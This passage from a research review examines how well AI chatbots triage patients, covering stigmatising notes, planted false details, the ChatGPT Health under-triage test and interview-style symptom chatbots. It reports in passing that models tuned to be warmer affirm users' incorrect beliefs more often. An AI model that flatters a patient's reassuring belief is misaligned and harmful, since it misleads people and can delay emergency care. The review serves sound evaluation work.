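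*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) comes closer to triage, comparing clinicians with five models on decisions that include whether a patient needs a visit. When the researchers gave patients' messages from a dataset called AskDocs an uncertain tone, clinicians made the right decision about a visit 85.7% of the time. Llama scored 81.8%, GPT-4o 78.5%, Qwen 74.8%, MedGemma 65.9% and DeepSeek 62.0%. On a second dataset, OncQA, clinicians scored 93.8% and the models between 61.4% and 88.9%. Some models handled hedged messages much worse than others, but a model that scored 62% might do just as badly on confident messages. Measuring the harm done by hedging requires the difference between each model's scores on the two versions.

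### False details and agreeable models

Patients also get facts wrong. A man may report that a hospital ruled out heart trouble last week, when the doctors actually tested his kidneys. Clinicians make errors too, such as copying an old diagnosis into the wrong record.

Omar and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sivanathan and colleagues, planted a fabricated detail in prompts, such as a laboratory value, a physical sign or a disease that does not exist. Models built clinical reasoning around the fabricated detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the countermeasure. MedMisBench (2026), a set of 10,932 medical questions, tests plausible falsehoods instead. Adding a misleading statement to the questions reduced average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Falsehoods written in authoritative clinical prose lowered accuracy more than those presented as opinion. This matters for triage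 models that read clinical notes, because a clinician's mistake sounds as authoritative as the rest of the note.

Neither result measures how well a model judges urgency. A model could discuss an imaginary disease at length and still send the patient to hospital, or spot the invention and still under-triage. Triage software usually cannot check what patients report, so it must rely on most of it, but it should allow for the chance that a statement is false.

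Even a small chance that a patient is mistaken can change the triage decision. Suppose a patient reports a sudden headache and says that a scan yesterday was clear. If the scan detects 95% of bleeds and gives no false positives, the patient's risk of a bleed falls from 8.3% to 0.45%. But if one in ten patients who say this had a different scan, or none, the average risk is 1.2%. If missing a bleed is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is about 1%. A model that assumes the statement is correct would therefore keep the patient at home, while one that allows for mistakes would refer them. Another option is a follow-up question about the type of scan.

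Patients are often mistaken about what their symptoms mean, and an agreeable chatbot may go along with a belief such as "I'm sure it's just stress." According to Sivanathan and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that tuning models to be warmer can make them err more often and affirm users' incorrect beliefs more often, especially when the user expresses distress. This is worrying for triage because frightened people are both the most in need of a kind reply and the most likely to want reassurance. The experiment did not involve dispositions, so it does not show how many emergencies a warmer model would miss. The ChatGPT Health test included a related change in which relatives played the symptoms down.

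### How clinicians word their notes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether a doctor's wording changes a model's advice, for example when the doctor writes that a patient "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" rather than that he "still has 10/10 pain". They wrote one neutral case each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then substituted up to 21 phrases that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, keeping vital signs and laboratory results the same. They combined each case's 15 versions with 128 sets of details such as name, age, gender and race, which made 1,920 queries per condition for every model.

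All nine models recommended less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. One such sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Letting the models reason at length before answering reduced the effect somewhat. Having them first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, apparently because they often failed to detect the stigmatising phrases that influenced them.

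The agreement between nine models is impressive, but the evidence is weaker than the number of queries suggests, because they all derive from four stories. Some substitutions also changed the facts. One neutral sentence says that the patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them. The stigmatising version omits the number of crises, says he is often in the department, and adds a diagnosis by calling him "narcotic dependent". Finally, the models were choosing treatments, and only the cirrhosis question, where the options included admission to hospital, resembled a disposition decision.

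Aljohani and colleagues, whose earlier study deleted facts from children's records, tested whether adding a single phrase to a case changed the urgency level that models assigned. They used 352 children's visits and 245 handbook-style cases. The added phrases stated, for example, that the family had no insurance, needed an interpreter or had arrived by ambulance, or that the department was overcrowded. The researchers instructed the models to ignore this kind of information. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still changed its level 16.0% of the time, and a version that the researchers had trained further on triage cases did so 5.3% of the time. The average shifts, counting unchanged cases as zero, were 0.171 and 0.053 levels, so nearly all the changes were by a single level. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not consistently steadier, and several of them shifted by more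 than one level more often.

The further-trained model is the steadiest, but it may still be wrong. A similar model in the team's earlier study disagreed with the nurse on a quarter of complete cases. Some of the added phrases carry medical information, regardless of the instructions. For example, an ambulance crew that warns the hospital in advance probably has a reason, and a child who was in hospital for a related complaint last month may well be at higher risk. Aljohani and colleagues accept that different shifts can mean different things.

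A simpler problem is that these tests compare each altered case with one that has no extra phrase, so a model that reacts to any added sentence appears biased about every characteristic tested. Comparing opposite descriptions, such as "insured" and "uninsured", would avoid this. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) uses such pairs, with a positive and a negative description for each of 32 patient characteristics.

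None of these experiments shows whether the changed answer was worse for the patient. Jarrett and colleagues addressed this in a study described in UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). Using records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they formed pairs of patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, though only one later deteriorated. Three open models then chose which patient should go first. With neutral records, all three chose the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record and counted how often the model switched to the other patient.

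*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the main results of 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused a harmful switch in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label caused harmful switches with every model and at both hospitals. Stigmatising wording was more harmful than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

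Here too, the wording changes also alter the clinical facts. In one pair, the neutral version is "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the stigmatising version is "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". If anything, the second patient needs closer attention, so a model that moves them down the queue is making a medical error as well as repeating a prejudice. The result is still useful to a hospital, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

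Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift in the study by Jarrett and colleagues. Omar and colleagues ran nine models on 1,000 emergency cases with 32 variants of each. According to a summary by Aljohani and colleagues, the models' recommendations differed by race, housing and income without medical justification. Both findings can be true, because Omar and colleagues looked for differences in the models' recommendations, while Jarrett and colleagues counted switches away from the patient who later got worse. A model could treat two groups differently without consistently choosing the wrong patient. The results of Jarrett and colleagues also varied a great deal between models, and choosing between two patients is easier than ordering a full waiting room.

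### Which models, and which outcomes

Much of this evidence concerns diagnosis or treatment, and its results do not carry over to urgency. With Auger and Scott's complete histories, for example, GPT-5.2 almost always named the right diagnosis but still gave 7% of emergencies an unsafe disposition.

| Test | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Auger and Scott | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini | Urgency, diagnosis, tests and drugs |
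| *Sense and Sensitivity* | GPT-4o, and models from the DeepSeek, MedGemma, Llama and Qwen families | Need for a visit and related decisions |
| Aljohani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and a further-trained 7B), four versions of MedGemma, MedLLaMA2-7B, GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | Urgency |
| Jarrett and colleagues, as described by UT Southwestern | Three open models | Which of two patients goes first |
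| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen-3.5, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5.0 | Treatment and attitude to the patient |

Only Huang and colleagues clearly tested models released in 2026, which made up six of their nine. The effect of stigmatising notes on treatment is therefore the only finding here that is well supported for recent models. These experiments did not test whether those models would also assign lower urgency to a stigmatised patient, or to one who leaves out most of the history.

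Repeating such tests costs little compared with a clinical trial, and Auger and Scott propose running theirs continuously because companies keep updating their models. They have not released the code that generates the patients because they fear that future models would learn the cases in training. Other teams therefore have to build their own test before they can check the result.

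## The ChatGPT Health test and the dispute over what it measured

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. The team's paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reported that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The team published its cases and the chatbot's answers, and two other groups have used them to dispute what that figure means.

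### Sixty cases, sixteen versions each

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine and made two vignettes from each. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians on the team independently chose the reference label from four levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes (the "clear" cases) and two neighbouring levels for the other half (the "edge" cases).

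Each vignette had 16 versions, covering every combination of four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether relatives or friends had played the symptoms down, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. The team entered each of the resulting 960 messages in a new conversation.

The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that every message told the chatbot to rely only on the information provided, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. This makes the answers easy to compare, but it rules out asking questions, which is the most useful response to an incomplete history.

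These are the results for the clear cases:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct answers | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The paper's abstract gives the shares of correct answers for non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%), but they are easy to misread as error rates because the abstract says the most dangerous failures were concentrated in these two groups. Pulse Today, a British news site for doctors, correctly reported that the chatbot identified non-urgent cases 35% of the time, which means it got 65% of them wrong. Most of these errors were off by a single level, though, and the chatbot sent none of the non-urgent patients to an emergency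 department.

Missing information explains much of this over-triage. The chatbot over-triaged 95.3% of non-urgent cases when it had only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it also had test results and measurements. In one scenario, a 24-year-old man had a sore throat and a slight fever. When the chatbot was told that his streptococcus test was negative and his white cell count was normal, it advised him to stay at home every time. Without those results, it usually told him to see a doctor within 48 hours. That counts as an error because both vignettes have the same reference label, but it is reasonable to advise a patient with these symptoms to see a doctor if he hasn't been tested.

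### Two patients behind the headline

The 52% comes from 33 of 64 answers to four vignettes, and those vignettes describe only two patients.

One patient is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the fuller vignette, the patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, is 62% of their personal best, and the carbon dioxide in their blood is slightly raised. Together with low oxygen, these results suggest that their breathing is starting to fail. The other patient is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty and mildly nauseated. The laboratory results show diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic.

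| Patient | Under-triaged with measurements | Under-triaged with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, says the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, and mentions asthma only as an example.

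If the 64 answers had concerned 64 different patients, the 95% confidence interval around the 52% would run from about 39% to 64%. But answers about the same patient tend to agree, which reduces how much each one adds:

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ [1 + (answers per patient − 1) × correlation]

Answers about the same patient have a correlation of about 0.67, so the 64 answers provide about as much information as three independent ones (64 ÷ (1 + 31 × 0.67)). The correlation is itself a rough estimate because it comes from only two patients. An interval based on the two patients' separate error rates, 87.5% and 15.6%, would cover everything from 0 to 100%.

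The choice of patients therefore largely determines the result. On 27 January, the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling all six conditions gives an under-triage rate of 17%. If the original test had included the stroke patient instead of the asthma patient, the headline rate would have been 8%. None of these figures estimates how often the chatbot would miss a real emergency, because nobody chose the conditions to match those of real users.

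The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer raised this problem before publication. The reviewer also noted that the model wasn't really tested 960 times if the variations hardly affected its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the emergency sample was small but replied that the failures were unambiguous. Their best evidence is the asthma case, in which the chatbot described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

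### When relatives play the symptoms down

The other widely quoted result is an odds ratio of 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) for a shift in the chatbot's recommendation when the message said that family or friends had minimised the symptoms. It applies only to the edge cases. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 answers without such a statement and in 32 of 240 with one, a fourfold increase. Those counts give a simple odds ratio of 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

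A shift was also not necessarily dangerous. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a minimising statement stayed within the levels the physicians had accepted. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department, the chatbot under-triaged 17.9% without a minimising statement and 13.4% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test shows that reassurance from relatives can sway ChatGPT Health when the right answer is debatable, but not that reassurance makes it miss a clear emergency.

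Other models can be more easily swayed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gave all 16 versions of each of the two symptom-only emergency vignettes to two other models. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all eight versions without a minimising statement, but in only one of the eight that included such a statement. For the asthma patient, the count fell from five to two. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in response to all 32 messages. These results again come from two patients, but the drop from eight to one is too large to dismiss as chance. A developer should therefore test the particular model it plans to use, and include emergencies.

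### The same cases in four formats

Patients don't usually write in headed sections or ask for a one-letter answer, as the test prompts did. A peer reviewer suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then converting its answers into triage levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the format, listed it as a limitation and confirmed that they had tried no other wording.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all 60 vignettes, each in the version without a minimising statement or an obstacle to care. They did not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. Each vignette appeared in its original wording and in a patient-style rewrite, and the models answered both versions by letter and in prose, which made four formats. A physician compared every rewrite with its source, and the team replaced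 eight that had altered the content or the urgency. Two language models then assigned a triage level to each prose answer.

| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

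The format changes overall accuracy by less than six percentage points but can triple the measured under-triage of emergencies, so a study that reported only accuracy would miss most of the effect.

The 17% in the top row can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 52% to show that the six models are three times as safe, because the 52% pools 16 versions of each vignette and the replication used only one. On that version, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, and its overall accuracy on the 60 vignettes was 80.0%, about the same as the other models'. The replication also has too few patients, as the original test did. With the original prompt, all eight errors that the six models made on emergencies came from the symptom-only asthma vignette.

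### How advice to be seen today became an error

When the six models answered in prose, they typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones now and be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. They told the asthma patient to go to urgent care or an emergency department within hours.

The four-level scale has nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". The two judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they often placed this same-day advice in the 24–48 hour category. All the prose answers to patient-style messages that counted as under-triage were in that category. When the researchers asked for a letter instead of prose, the tested models chose the emergency department for the ketoacidosis patient every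 time.

The judges sometimes disagreed about how to classify such advice. For the symptom-only ketoacidosis vignette in its original wording, one judge found emergency advice in one of six prose answers, and the other found it in five of the same six. The under-triage rate was therefore 83% according to the first judge and 17% according to the second.

A physician on the team separately assessed the safety of 23 answers, a sample weighted towards difficult cases, and rated 20 as safe, including two about these emergencies. This is one person's opinion, and the researchers say it doesn't establish that any model's advice is safe. Conditional advice also requires the patient to take a reading, understand it and act on it while ill. On the other hand, 60% of the prose answers in patient-style tests made the urgency depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a direct question,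 but the test ended before the patient could reply.

This scoring problem does not directly explain the original 52%, because ChatGPT Health chose its own letters and nobody had to interpret its prose. The gap in the scale may still have contributed. A model that assessed the asthma patient as needing care within hours had to choose either a slower level or a more urgent one. Several of ChatGPT Health's explanations recommended "prompt" evaluation or treatment even though it had chosen the slower level.

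The replication cannot show how much of the difference comes from scoring. The models gave a new answer in each format, so they may have changed their advice as well as how they expressed it.

### Why the researchers withdrew their rescue claim

An earlier version of the replication had a bolder title, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, and claimed that natural interaction rescued the models' performance. It used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Across five models, accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with patient-style messages.

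The effect was largest in an asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they answered in prose, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

On the original 60 vignettes, however, patient-style messages with prose answers scored 3.1 points lower overall than the original prompt, and requiring a letter instead of prose improved the score on those messages. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore state that their earlier claim does not hold in general, and they have changed the paper's title to say that format matters as well as capability.

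They give several reasons for the reversal. The new scenarios were different cases, and some of the patient-style versions left out measurements. The earlier comparison removed both the general instructions to the model and the answer format, so it couldn't show which change helped. Finally, the researchers could read letter answers directly but relied on the judging models to interpret prose ones. In both experiments each model received only one message, so neither tested a conversation.

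### Stating how bad a missed emergency is

A chatbot can under-triage because it fails to recognise danger, or because it recognises it but requires too much certainty before referring anyone. Yamin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using the same vignettes.

One study asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. Comparing the answers gives an estimate of how much weight a model puts on a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral. A model that refers every patient with a probability above 20%, and no others, acts as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

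The main analysis covered 576 of the original 960 versions. It counted the 64 clear emergency versions as emergencies and excluded cases for which the physicians accepted either an emergency visit or a doctor within 48 hours. The models' probabilities ranked patients very well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. ChatGPT Health's published answers caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. With no instruction about costs, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and had false alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

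ChatGPT Health's balance between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals is hard to defend even against the least favourable combination of those figures, a model that catches 94% of emergencies with 28% false alarms. In this test, that model would miss about 29 fewer emergencies and make about 92 more unnecessary referrals. It would be the better choice if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

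Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used. When they stated in the prompt that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% without more unnecessary referrals. They conclude that an unstated preference against referral explains much of the under-triage.

They acknowledge that a high threshold can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false alarm rate. They also couldn't reproduce the product, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

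A result from Yamin and colleagues complicates this explanation. They recovered the default cost ratios of 18 model configurations and found moderate to strong weighting towards safety. If GPT-5-mini is weighted towards safety by default, the way OpenAI set up ChatGPT Health may have made it less likely to refer patients.

The high AUROCs also depend on the same two emergency patients. A larger analysis of 1,248 versions added the textbook emergencies and counted the borderline urgent cases as emergencies too. Its AUROCs were lower, between 0.88 and 0.94, but still show good ranking.

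Some models respond weakly to a stated ratio. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their decisions when they answered without a reasoning step. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted theirs in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely even with minimal reasoning. A service that states a ratio in its prompt needs to measure the resulting referrals to check that the instruction had the intended effect.

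Longer instructions are no more reliable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like an experienced triage clinician and to distinguish how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention. In a single run, GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer for 90.0% of the vignettes, the best result in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for only 66.7%, well below its score in any of the four main formats.

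Most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, even though they ranked patients well. A hospital can partly compensate for this by having clinicians review some local cases and choosing the threshold that works best on those cases. If a model estimates a 40% risk for patients whose true risk is 10%, a service that wants to refer at 10% can set the model's threshold at 40%. This works only while the relationship between estimated and true risk stays the same, and the drift in the Perth hospital's records suggests that it may not.

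Asking a model how confident it is in its chosen level is much less useful. ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the confidence ratings were high. These included the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, so sending only low-confidence answers to a nurse would have caught none of them.

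### OpenAI's reply and what survives

OpenAI welcomed the research but disputed its relevance. According to DHInsights, a spokesperson said the company designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which users add context through follow-up questions. Pulse Today reports that OpenAI also said the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continually updates the model.

The objection about conversation is fair, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot would have sent the asthma patient to hospital if it had asked follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users give less complete information than the vignettes did, so the chatbot is unlikely to perform better in real use. Their own results don't consistently support this. The chatbot under-triaged the ketoacidosis patient five times when it had the laboratory results and never when it had only the symptoms. In several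 of the wrong answers, it cited normal findings, such as a stable potassium level, as reassuring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose what they call the most important missing experiment, in which researchers script the patient's replies in advance so that a model can ask questions before it decides.

The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because it comes from only two patients. The finding about the asthma patient with measurements is more reliable. ChatGPT Health under-triaged that patient in 13 of 16 versions, while the six models in the replication chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the same prompt. The message contained the warning signs, and having to answer with a letter can't be the whole cause if other models chose the emergency department under the same requirement. A high referral threshold may be part of the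 cause, but that would still be a fault in the product. The reference label remains in doubt, because the physician who audited the replication did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. The label is more doubtful for the symptom-only version, because the researchers kept it after removing the measurements that best justified it.

Neither reanalysis tested ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which directs people with suicidal thoughts to a helpline. For one patient who had thought of a suicide method, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, though those results were irrelevant to the danger. The banner never appeared in 10 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. This inconsistency does not depend on the letter scale or on how anyone scored the advice.

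Ramaswamy and colleagues also say that the banner's behaviour was inverted, because it appeared more reliably when patients had no method in mind. The evidence for this is weaker. The banner appeared in 17% of answers to patients with a method and 24% of answers to actively suicidal patients without one, and all the appearances in each group came from a single scenario.

The point about updates limits what the test can show about the current product. In July 2026, OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a new space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Newer general-purpose models still under-triage some high-risk cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested models on breathing and lung questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases,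 Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. The cases and scoring differ from those of the January test, so the lower rates don't show that OpenAI has fixed the asthma error.

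## Studies with real people describing their own symptoms

In the ChatGPT Health test, researchers wrote every message and the chatbot had to decide after reading just one. A University of Oxford trial instead recruited 1,298 members of the public. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models named the right condition in 94.9% of cases from curated text, but in fewer than 34.5% when people conveyed the case themselves. They also report that people who used a model did no better than people who didn't.

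### Five styles of interview

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with symptoms of their own, whereas the Oxford participants relayed invented cases. The researchers invited Fitbit users in the United States to discuss their symptoms with an experimental chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned each person one of five interview styles, which differed only in the instructions to the model.

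| Style | What the instructions told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Base | Respond as it normally would, but only about health |
| Fixed questions | Work through a set list of questions |
| Flexible questions | Collect the same information in its own words and skip whatever doesn't apply |
| Dynamic, live list | Choose its own questions and give five possible diagnoses after every reply |
| Dynamic, final list | Choose its own questions and give possible diagnoses only at the end |

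The set list, which doctors learn in training, covers where the symptoms are, when they started, how severe and frequent they are, what makes them better or worse, other medical conditions, risk factors and the effect on daily life. In every style except the base one, the model had to lead the interview, ask at most two questions at a time and finish within about six turns.

Participants could report the diagnosis they had received from a health professional, either straight away or two weeks later, and 1,228 did. Clinicians judged 517 of these cases. An answer counted as accurate if the reported diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five suggestions. Each of the four model-led styles was more accurate than the base style, by about 28% on average. The two styles built on the doctors' list scored 77.5% and the two dynamic styles 72.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.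 However, with only about 100 cases per style, the study could easily have missed a real difference of five points.

Two conversations in the paper show an interview failing and succeeding. In one, the person began with the single word "Fatigue". The chatbot replied with a bulleted list of questions about duration, pattern, severity and other symptoms, and the person answered "Headache". After a second list of questions and another short reply, the chatbot offered general causes of tiredness, from anaemia to poor sleep. The person's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder. In the other conversation, the chatbot spread its questions over several turns. The person said they had needed to urinate urgently for three days, with mild pain and no fever, and the chatbot correctly ranked a urinary tract infection first. This person also volunteered much more at the start, so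 the interview style was not the only difference.

Part of the 28% may be due to missing lists of diagnoses rather than to questions. The base instructions put less emphasis on finishing with such a list, and for one analysis the researchers had to add lists afterwards to base conversations that lacked them. If the base chatbot more often stopped at general advice, it lost marks for the missing list as well as for missing facts.

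Breda and colleagues argue that the major consumer chatbots all leave the user in charge of the conversation, as the base style did, and could become more accurate by interviewing people first. How much today's chatbots would gain is uncertain, because Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model. However, newer Gemini models produced only slightly better lists of diagnoses from the same transcripts, which suggests that a better model can't do much to make up for a poor interview after it has ended.

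### Clinicians reading the same conversations

Three family physicians provided the comparison with human doctors. For each of the 517 cases, two of them read the conversation with the chatbot's suggestions removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third ranked their lists and the chatbot's without knowing the source of each, then checked all three against the reported diagnosis.

The third physician ranked the chatbot's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The chatbot's list was also more accurate than the physician's, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This ratio is based only on cases in which just one of the two lists contained the reported diagnosis. The chatbot's list was the correct one in about 72% of those cases.

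These physicians could read the conversation but could not ask questions. A doctor leading the interview might have asked different questions, and would usually also have seen the patient. The result shows that the model was better at interpreting a finished transcript, but doesn't show whether it was better at interviewing. Breda and colleagues think this limitation had little effect, because the chatbot also outperformed the physicians on conversations that contained enough information for a diagnosis.

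When the physicians were confident in their own lists, they did about as well as the chatbot. The chatbot did better when they were unsure, which the researchers interpret as robustness to sparse information. They also mention that the model may be listing the most common illnesses that fit the symptoms. This works well for everyday complaints but is dangerous in triage. A careful doctor might use one of the five places on the list for a serious condition that is probably absent, which would make the patient safer but lower the doctor's accuracy in this study.

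In the same paper, Gemini's accuracy also varied with the type of input. Its first five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 91.5% of 50 structured vignettes, 77.7% of 1,509 people who filled in a detailed symptom survey, and 72.6% of the 1,228 people in the app who reported a diagnosis. Another Gemini model scored the last two groups and was somewhat more lenient than the physicians. The fall of 19 percentage points from vignettes to conversations is much smaller than the fall of about 60 in the Oxford trial, but the two studies measured different things. The SymptomAI study scored the chatbot's list, not what the person concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, according to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models often named the correct condition during a conversation but the final decision did not include it.

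### What a diagnosis score leaves out

SymptomAI gave triage advice. In the model-led styles, its instructions were to recommend immediate care when the symptoms or a possible diagnosis clearly warranted it. The physicians answered questions about possible harm, but the study did not score the triage advice against a reference label for urgency, so it provides no rate of under-triage or over-triage. The diagnosis scores give only a hint of how good the advice was. Among 105 people with heart or circulation problems, the chatbot's list left out the reported diagnosis for 32, but whether the list included the diagnosis does not establish whether the person received the right advice about where to go.

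Another problem for triage is that the fixed questions cover when the symptoms started but not how quickly they peaked. A patient with a bleed around the brain could answer every question truthfully and never mention that the pain peaked within seconds. The dynamic styles allowed questions about this, but their instructions were to find the condition that best explained the symptoms, not to rule out the dangerous ones. A triage service would have to add red flag questions for each main complaint.

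With those questions added, a structured interview would be a good safeguard against red flags going unmentioned, because the record would contain a yes, a no or a "don't know" for each one. The model should also perform better when a service moves from telephone to chat, since it would depend less on what people volunteer. The safeguard covers only the questions on the list, and it relies on people understanding them and answering honestly.

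The SymptomAI data have other weaknesses:

- Participants reported their own diagnoses, which they may have misremembered or misunderstood. Some already had the diagnosis when they opened the app, and people who have lived with an illness for years may describe it much as their doctor would.
- Only 9% of the people who completed a conversation reported a diagnosis. To be eligible for the physicians' review, a person also had to have typed at least ten words, and a Gemini model had to judge that the conversation could support a diagnosis. The worst interviews therefore dropped out before anyone scored them.
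- The filtering came after the random assignment. If people abandoned one style more often than another, or if the filter removed more conversations from one style, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.
- The participants were Fitbit users who had agreed to take part in research. About 68% were women and only 5% were 70 or older.
- Google developed the chatbot, ran the study and analysed the results. It is releasing the conversations, without identifying details, to qualified researchers, who can check the analysis.

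### Asking is not the same as asking well

An earlier experiment appears to contradict SymptomAI. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations. A model received a patient's age, sex and main complaint along with a multiple-choice question, and could either answer immediately or first ask a simulated patient for more information. Models were on average 11.3% less accurate, in relative terms, when they could ask questions than when they had to answer from the opening information alone. Sivanathan and colleagues cite this figure as a maximum, but it is an average.

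For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, accuracy was 55.8% with the full record, 45.6% with the opening information only, and 42.2% when it could ask questions. In most cases the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or requested facts that the simulated patient's record didn't contain. Removing either kind of exchange raised accuracy by about two points. When the researchers removed the repeated questions and rewrote the rest of the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with the opening information only. The patient's answers therefore contained useful facts, but the model used them poorly when they were scattered through a dialogue.

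Li and colleagues got better results by having the model decide whether to ask a question separately from choosing which one to ask. Before each turn, the model rated its confidence three times on a five-point scale, writing down its reasons each time, and the researchers averaged the ratings. If the average fell below a threshold, the model asked another question. Otherwise, it answered. This raised accuracy by 22.3% over the basic question-asking version and closed about half the accuracy gap between having only the opening information and having the full record.

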